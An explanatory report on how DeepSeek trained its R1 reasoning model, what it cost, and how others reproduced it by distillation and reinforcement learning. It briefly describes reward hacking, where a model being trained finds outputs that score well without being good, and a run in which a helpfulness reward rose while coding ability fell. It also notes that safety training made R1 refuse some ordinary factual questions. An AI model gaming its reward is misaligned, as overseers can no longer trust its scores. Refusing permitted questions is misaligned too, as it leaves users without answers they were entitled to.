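# How DeepSeek R1 changed views on the cost and diffusion of reasoning capabilities

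## How DeepSeek trained R1, and what was known before it

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before giving an answer. In these steps it may check a calculation or drop one approach and try another. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored roughly as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had been introduced four months earlier. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek made its model open-weight, letting anyone download the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also described the training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The release changed many people's estimates of how much a reasoning model costs to build and how long the first company to build one can expect to go without rivals.

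### Base models, reinforcement learning and o1

To train a language model, developers first feed a neural network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters until it predicts each next token well. The resulting base model does little more than continue text, so when given an exam question, it may answer or continue with the next question. Developers have usually then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces its own answer, a procedure assigns the answer a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

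For chatbots, the reward typically came from another neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and preferences are hard to score. Mathematics and code suit RL better because a program can check whether an answer is right, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains. Researchers had also known since 2022 that a model solves more arithmetic and logic problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps first. These steps are called its chain of thought.

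OpenAI combined the two in o1, announced on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale RL had trained the model to use its chain of thought productively. Its accuracy rose with more RL during training and with more time spent reasoning on each question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this training.

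By the autumn of 2024, everyone in the field knew that RL could greatly improve reasoning, but OpenAI's o1 announcement did not describe the algorithm, the training data or the rewards. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, apart from a few showcase examples, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Hiding them made the model harder to imitate, because a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning traces is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner, as Epoch AI pointed out in an analysis of R1 soon after its release.

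DeepSeek tried two methods from the published research before settling on a much simpler one of its own. The first was the process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the end. DeepSeek found it hard to define a "step" in general reasoning and harder to judge steps automatically. Using a network to score steps also risks reward hacking, in which the model under training finds outputs that score well without being good. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many branching continuations. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search needs a second network to guide it, which DeepSeek could not train well enough. DeepSeek says its failures do not show that either approach is unworkable.

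### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning straight from a base model

DeepSeek trained both R1 and its experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, from a strong base model it already had. This was V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek-V3 before any fine-tuning. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, having trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because most of the network is divided into sub-networks called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them.

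DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no worked human solutions to copy. During training, each question goes into a short template with instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another, but no advice on how to reason. The model then writes 16 answers, which ordinary programs grade by comparing the final result with a reference answer for mathematics and by running tests for code. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a separate rule rewards the required format. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to grade R1-Zero's answers because of the risk of reward hacking.

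DeepSeek said little about the questions at first. In April 2025 *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, could describe them only as reasoning data "from unknown sources". The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, listed 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in the sciences and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness it could not easily determine.

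### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward of 1 means little without knowing how often the model already gets that question right, so RL algorithms compare each reward with a baseline. The usual algorithm for language models, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a value model, a second network of about the same size that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. This second network takes a lot of memory and compute. Its predictions are also unreliable for long chains of thought, because the language model may later revise what it wrote early on.

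Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024, drops the value model and takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question. For answer *i* in a group of *n*, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token of the right answers somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less likely. It caps the gain in the training objective from changing an answer's probability in a single update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek periodically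 replaced with a newer one.

When answers are rewarded only as right or wrong, a correct answer carries more weight the rarer it is. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √3, or about 1.73. If only one is right, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87.

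If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved more generally, in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, that with right-or-wrong rewards, a question's update is the contrast between its right and wrong answers multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is largest (0.5) when the group splits evenly, and it falls to zero as the answers become all right or all wrong.

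This is why the base model matters so much. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16 answers is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 1% at a success rate of 25%, 44% at 5%, and 85% at 1%. A weak model therefore uses most of its computing time writing answers that change nothing. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups would be unanimous at the common group size of eight.

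Some direct evidence also suggests that RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally at the task. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that the share of questions on which every answer failed correlated strongly with worse performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). A worse model would fail more questions outright anyway, so the correlation does not establish causation. DeepSeek's own early failures are stronger evidence. It first tried this kind of RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size does not fully explain the difference, because in a separate experiment DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's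 own fine-tuned version.

### What the run produced, and the "aha moment"

The R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps. At each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for about 5.3 million answers in all. Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 37.8% for the average human competitor. (The 77.9% figure is from later versions of the paper; the figure in the original January 2025 version was 71.0%.) The gains came mostly on hard problems. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy on the easiest three levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

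The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with more checking and backtracking. In one much-quoted example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. *DeepSeek-R1* presented this as reasoning behaviour that had emerged from incentives alone.

The strong form of that reading did not last long. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested V3-Base, before any RL, on 500 MATH problems and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem", as did nearly all the other base models tested. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. The self-talk may be partly stylistic, since *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication in which a model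 came to correct itself in complex ways without ever adopting the "wait, wait" style. DeepSeek's own word counts fit the more moderate view that RL amplified a habit the base model had picked up from its training text. Reflective words became five to seven times as frequent over the run, and "wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's answers may have grown longer partly because of a bias in its training algorithm, GRPO. Liu and colleagues showed that the original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. This reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, which encourages the model to make wrong answers longer. It is unclear how much this affected R1-Zero, because the formula DeepSeek published for R1 omits the division.

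A related doubt concerns V3-Base's training data. DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* supplement that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text on purpose. The claim of "no human reasoning examples" is therefore true of the RL stage but not of the model's earlier training. To address the doubt, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. RL still nearly tripled the score of the ordinary fine-tuned version. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes a researcher who considered the evidence "fairly clear" by then that pure RL can reach very high performance.

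### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, probably because V3-Base had learned mainly from Chinese and English text. It was also bad at ordinary requests. It scored 46.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, compared with 86.1 for the standard V3 chatbot. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

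R1's training began with a "cold start", in which DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand long chains of thought in a readable style. DeepSeek sampled many of these from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a legible format, and had human annotators and the V3 chatbot rewrite them. This addressed poor readability and the instability of early RL. It also gave R1 its habit of reasoning in the first person. DeepSeek warned that it had engineered this vivid style and that users should not take it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

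DeepSeek then used RL on reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for language consistency, measured as the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. This kept the model from mixing languages, but in a test on a smaller model, coding scores were slightly lower with the reward than without it.

The model could now reason legibly, but its training had covered only questions with checkable answers. The third stage was meant to broaden its abilities. DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. For some questions that simple rules could not grade, V3 compared the answer with a reference. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them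 reused from V3's training, and fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on all 804,745 examples.

DeepSeek finished training R1 with a second round of RL. It kept rule-based rewards for reasoning questions, but for general requests it used the kind of neural reward models it had avoided earlier, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The earlier problem with such models appeared in one experiment, where the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The safety training also made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, so it scored below V3.

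Most of the mathematical ability came from RL on the base model, and the longer pipeline made it usable. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%) and lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). But on IFEval, which tests instruction following, the score rose from 46.6 to 83.3. Programming also improved. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a coding test, accuracy was 17.1% for R1-Zero, then 23.2%, 30.4%, 33.2% and 34.4% after R1's successive stages.

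### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It took o1's scores from official reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

| Test | Content | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
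| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Epoch AI compared R1 and o1 on the 11 results available for both and found o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are the same Codeforces performance, reported as a rating and as a percentile, so it is fairer to say the models split the results evenly. Several of the gaps are too small to mean much. The 0.6-point gap on AIME, for example, is less than one question. The gap on SimpleQA is clearly larger, but something other than the reasoning training probably caused it. GPT-4o, without any such training, already scored 38.2% there, while V3 scored 24.9%, and RL on mathematics and code does not add facts that the base model never learned.

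Developers tend to publish comparisons that favor them, and test questions can leak into training data. DeepSeek filtered out text that overlapped with the tests but conceded that its filter could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero under the MIT License, which permits nearly any use, together with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Users could read R1's full chain of thought. The paper described the algorithm, reward rules and order of the training stages, and listed approaches that had failed. DeepSeek released code for running the model, but its list of releases includes no training code. Except for samples, it also withheld the training data, both the RL questions and the 800,000 fine-tuning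 examples. The January 2025 version of the paper omitted the cost of the reinforcement learning and some of the run's settings, such as the number of questions in each step.

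## What R1 cost, from the first claims to the published figures

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper gave no cost for R1, so the press and investors used the only dollar figure the company had published, about $6 million. That was the cost of training V3, whose base version DeepSeek had turned into R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip designed for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

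This is a final-run cost, the price of the chip time for the run that produced the released model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it contributes.) Many people nonetheless took $6 million as the full price of catching up with OpenAI. The bank BofA called the figure "misleading" because of these omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

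On 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Reuters later reported that investors sold technology stocks because they worried that cheaper models threatened the dominance of Nvidia and other leading AI companies (*China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, CTV News). If a few million dollars of chip time could produce a model as good as o1, the industry might already have bought too many chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointing out that prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 were rising.

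Others suspected that DeepSeek was hiding its real spending. Patel and colleagues thought the company had deliberately left R1's computing costs out of the paper because publishing them would reveal that it owned more chips than its public image suggested.

### Checking the V3 figure

Epoch AI tested the V3 figure by working out how much arithmetic the training required. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. For V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

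6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision DeepSeek used. In the 2.66 million GPU-hours that Epoch AI attributed to V3's pre-training, the chips could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Pre-training V3 needed only 23% of that. If DeepSeek had secretly used more chip time, its efficiency would have been even lower, so the reported hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design.

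Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. The likely reason is that V3 is divided into experts, most of which sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to eight of them and back. Epoch AI estimated that the outgoing transfers on the first pass alone could take more than 11 days over the network between servers, in a run that lasted about 55 days, and training repeats such transfers several times. DeepSeek had to overlap the transfers with calculation and steer tokens towards experts on nearby chips.

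*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas and reached a similar result of 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it implies a rent of about $1.16 per GPU-hour instead of $2. Neither check proves that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. As Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the amount of text it was trained on.

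### The bill for R1 itself

In January 2025 outsiders could only estimate the cost of turning V3-Base into R1. Epoch AI took the number of training steps and the average answer length from the paper's charts, and borrowed the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work. It estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as they had for V3. It warned that the borrowed settings were the largest source of uncertainty, but it thought the error could go either way and kept $1 million as its estimate for all the training between V3 and R1.

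DeepSeek published the actual figures in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It had trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours. With V3 added, the final-run costs are:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
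| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for R1 without V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total with V3 | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The popular figure of $6 million was therefore almost right as a final-run cost for R1 and its base model together, although it had come from V3 alone. The new figure of $294,000 was easy to mistake for the full cost of training R1. The Reuters report set it beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was describing the training of whole models, while the $294,000 covered only the training that turned the base model into R1, about 5% of the combined cost.

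The published figure is DeepSeek's own, but it is plausible. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a similar case from another Chinese company, the reasoning model MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $530,000. DeepSeek's disclosure also weakens the suspicion that it had kept quiet to conceal its chips, since R1 needed a quarter as many as V3, whose cluster was already public.

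Epoch AI's $1 million was a reasonable guess, but it contained two large errors that partly cancelled out. This comparison is the author's own. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, or about 524 million answers. The real run produced about 5.3 million, roughly a hundredth as many. Yet R1-Zero cost about a fifth of the estimate, so each answer took about 20 times as much chip time as Epoch AI had assumed. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI supposed, the chips did useful arithmetic at about 1% of their maximum rate. Longer answers would raise that to perhaps 2 or 3%, still below the 5% that Epoch AI had considered unrealistically low.

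The low efficiency probably arises because a model generates one token at a time, which a chip does efficiently only when it works on many answers at once. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers per round, or 16 per chip. The run had 650 rounds in 198 hours, about 18 minutes each. A single answer of 32,768 tokens, the length limit for most of the run, would take 11 minutes at 50 tokens a second, the speed of DeepSeek's public service at the time. Many chips may have been mostly idle while the longest answers finished. DeepSeek evidently knew of the problem, since the supplement describes a technique for completing the longest answers sooner.

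### What the bill leaves out

Before the main run, DeepSeek experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. It mentioned these experiments in the supplement but didn't give their hours or cost. The $294,000 also excludes earlier research, failed runs, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

Few developers publish enough to show how much such work adds. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. For one stage of fine-tuning, the developers tried four learning rates (the size of the adjustments made to the parameters) in parallel, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. In a later stage, a full set of trials should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. A final-run cost would normally leave out the rejected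 settings and the time spent waiting. The developers instead reported elapsed time, which was about 56 days on 1,024 H100s.

The largest omission from the $6 million figure is the cost of chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The generation also includes the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading, serving customers and research. R1 used about 1% of the estimated 50,000 chips and V3 about 4%. Patel and colleagues compared the $6 million figure to taking one part from a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the product.

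Their estimate is uncertain, and a later source conflicts with it. In July 2026 a transcript spread online of remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had supposedly made to investors. In the version published by the Chinese financial site Gelonghui, Liang says that the company has computing power of about 20,000 "H equivalents", most of them delivered in the previous month or two, and that the previous year's total was fairly small. Zhang reported the same number in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text by then. Another published version, Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), dates the meeting to 20 May and warns that the text was produced by speech-recognition software and edited by an AI system, and that numbers may be wrong. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral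 posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after the remarks went viral. This suggests that the company took the leak seriously, but it doesn't confirm any of the numbers.

Part of the conflict could come from the units, since an H20 would count as only a fraction of an H100. But the 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s that Patel and colleagues counted in January 2025 would already total 20,000, and the transcript dates the arrival of most of that capacity to spring 2026. Either SemiAnalysis counted too many chips or included High-Flyer's, or the transcript's number is too low. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was talking to investors whose money would buy more chips. DeepSeek also had a reason to say little about H100s, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained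 "large volumes" of H100s despite the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

On either account, the chips cost far more than the final training runs. Amodei put the price of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, even the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have cost about $40 million, seven times as much as the final runs of V3 and R1 combined.

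### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3's final training run cost no less than other developers could have expected by then, which would make its low cost unremarkable. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei made the argument in an essay calling for stricter controls on chip exports to China, so the inputs to his argument deserve scrutiny.

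Amodei guessed that compute multipliers, improvements that give the same capability for a fraction of the computing power, were cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. The American models that V3 came close to, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were up to a year older, so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. Amodei also judged V3 weaker than those models, a gap he equated with halving the training budget. Together, the two factors (4 × 2) mean that a cost eight times lower would have been "on trend".

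Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost about $45 million (8 × $5.6 million), V3 would be on trend. If it cost $30 million, V3 would be only about five times cheaper and would fall short of the trend. That is why Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend "at best".

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team had estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year, and Amodei guessed that the rate had since risen to fourfold. At the old rate, the expected saving is 1.68 × 2 = 3.4-fold, and V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million.

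Some evidence favors a rate closer to Amodei's. Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of a fourfold gain a year. Epoch AI noted that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing power to train as V3 and performed significantly worse. Meta released it eight months before V3, so this one comparison implies a gain of at least 2.8-fold a year, although the two companies may have differed in skill. Epoch AI also put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American developers in software efficiency. At a fourfold annual rate, six months amounts to a factor of two, which matches Amodei's figure for how much weaker V3 was.

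Amodei's case is therefore reasonable but not proven, and it applies to V3 more than to R1, because no cost trend existed yet for reasoning training. He also estimated that producing R1 from V3 had been "very cheap", and the September figures supported that.

### Training cost and the price to users

Much of the alarm in January concerned a different number, the price of using the model. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, so little that many people feared AI models would become a commodity (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025, *DeepSeek Debrief*). OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times as much. Training costs do not explain this gap, because a developer pays for training once, while the cost of serving each customer depends on the chips, the size of the model and how efficiently it runs. The price also includes the seller's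 margin.

Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference between o1 and R1 to margins. It believed that OpenAI charged far more than o1 cost to run while DeepSeek charged little more than its costs, though R1 might also be somewhat cheaper to run. Patel and colleagues, too, thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They added that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1.

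DeepSeek's own figures contradict the idea that it made almost nothing on each sale. In February 2025 it published daily revenue of $562,027 and a profit margin of 545%, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The revenue was theoretical because DeepSeek had priced all its traffic, including free use of its app, at R1's rates. But the margin indicates that DeepSeek charged paying customers about 6.5 times what the chips cost to run. In the unconfirmed 2026 transcript, Liang describes pricing later models similarly, at about six times cost, which recovers the cost of the hardware in ten months.

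If that margin is accurate, R1's output cost DeepSeek roughly $0.34 per million tokens. For margins alone to explain the price gap, OpenAI would have had to sell o1's output at more than 170 times its cost. o1 probably also cost considerably more to run per token. OpenAI has not published o1's size or running costs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 27-fold price difference came from efficiency and how much from profit.

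## How others reproduced R1, and by which routes

Without DeepSeek's data or training code, other developers could try to reproduce R1 in two ways. They could distill a finished reasoning model, which means training a weaker model to imitate its answers, or they could run reinforcement learning on a base model. Distillation costs far less than reinforcement learning and gives small models better scores, but it needs a reasoning model to copy, and only reinforcement learning tests whether DeepSeek's recipe works.

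### Distillation

DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. It fine-tuned them on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1's training, with no RL afterwards. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to rebuild R1 in the open, later repeated DeepSeek's tests of the distilled models.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 (DeepSeek) | AIME 2024 (Hugging Face) | GPQA Diamond (DeepSeek) |
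|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 65.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 43.9% | 49.0% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 63.0% | 65.2% |

Hugging Face's AIME scores were lower than DeepSeek's for five of the six models, by up to seven points, or about two of the exam's 30 problems. The 1.5B model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, still beat GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%) at competition mathematics. On graduate-level science, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o (49.9%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (65.0%).

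DeepSeek also compared RL and distillation on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while distillation from R1 brought it to 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, RL reached 40.2% and distillation 57.2%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* concludes that RL on a smaller model takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. A weak model has to produce good solutions by chance before RL can reward them, whereas distillation trains it on solutions R1 has already found.

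Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how few examples distillation needs. They distilled from Google's Gemini instead of R1, so their model tests the method but does not reproduce R1. They collected 59,029 questions with Gemini's reasoning, discarded any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about 7 GPU-hours, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. At answering time, whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the stop marker and appended "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised the score to 56.7%, above OpenAI's o1-preview (44.6%) but far below R1 (79.8%).

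The 7 GPU-hours, like DeepSeek's $294,000, cover only the final run. They leave out generating 59,000 reasoning traces, screening them with two other models, and the rejected experiments. The selection mattered, since training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave no clear improvement over the selected 1,000.

Only about 54% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions were correct, so the model probably learned how to work through problems more than it learned any particular mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already acquired the ability to reason in pre-training, and that fine-tuning only activated it.

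Hugging Face's Open R1 project had three tasks: replicate the distilled models, replicate the RL behind R1-Zero, and then take a base model through the whole pipeline. Because DeepSeek had not released its 800,000 training examples, Hugging Face used R1 to generate 350,000 checked reasoning traces. According to Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, the team also had to extend the context window of its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to 32,000 tokens and find the best mixture of mathematics, code and science by trial and error. The resulting model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's 7B model in the same test, but did worse on MATH-500 (89.0% compared with 93.5%). Hugging Face announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first task, replicating a distilled model, but the project page does not show that it completed the other two.

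### Running the reinforcement learning again

The first widely noticed RL reproduction appeared within days of R1. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion parameters on multiplication and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used veRL, an open RL library, in place of DeepSeek's unpublished training code. The model learned to search for solutions and check them, and repeating the experiment costs under $30, according to the project page. TinyZero reproduced the effect behind R1-Zero on narrow puzzles, but it was far from a general reasoning model. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* nevertheless presented it as a copy of R1.

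Two larger efforts in early 2025 aimed to match the 47.0% that DeepSeek's own RL experiment on Qwen2.5-32B scored on AIME 2024. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached 48.1% with the same base model and 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, which they had to assemble themselves. They simplified the method by rewarding only correct answers, dropping the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and going back to PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO replaced. For the final stage, they used about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

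Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps was much larger. They used 8,192 answers per step, or about 9.8 million over 1,200 steps. If DeepSeek's 32B run used the same batch size as R1-Zero, 512 answers per step, its 10,000 steps used about 5.1 million. The open version may therefore have needed more answers in total. Their paper gives no cost in dollars or GPU-hours.

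ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more trouble with GRPO itself. *DAPO* (2025), written with researchers at Tsinghua University, reports that a plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30% on AIME 2024. The paper suggests that DeepSeek had left out critical details. Its repairs raised the score to 50% on 17,000 mathematics problems, each rewritten to have a whole-number answer:

- The original setup punished any answer that ran past the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring such answers raised the score to 36%, and a later change, a penalty that grows gradually near the limit, added 3 points.
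- GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% has practically no limit. Unusual ideas therefore spread slowly, and the model soon writes nearly identical answers. Loosening the upper limit to 1.28 added 2 points.
- Giving every token equal weight, instead of every answer, added 1 point and made training more stable.
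- Discarding questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, and drawing new ones until the batch was full, added 8 points, the largest gain of any single change.

ByteDance's suspicion about missing details was at least partly right. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* disclosed that DeepSeek had set the parameter behind this limit to 10 in R1's first RL stage, fifty times the usual 0.2, and warned that lower values could harm performance. *DAPO* counts its steps in updates of 512 answers, so its claim to have needed half of DeepSeek's steps is sounder than the claim that it needed a tenth. Its step count implies roughly 2.6 million answers, plus those it generated and discarded.

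Both projects matched an experiment that DeepSeek had run on a much smaller model than R1 and had judged inferior to distillation, but neither matched R1 itself. Models smaller than that one did worse. With the *Open-Reasoner-Zero* recipe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 17.9% on AIME 2024 and the 1.5B version reached 3.5%.

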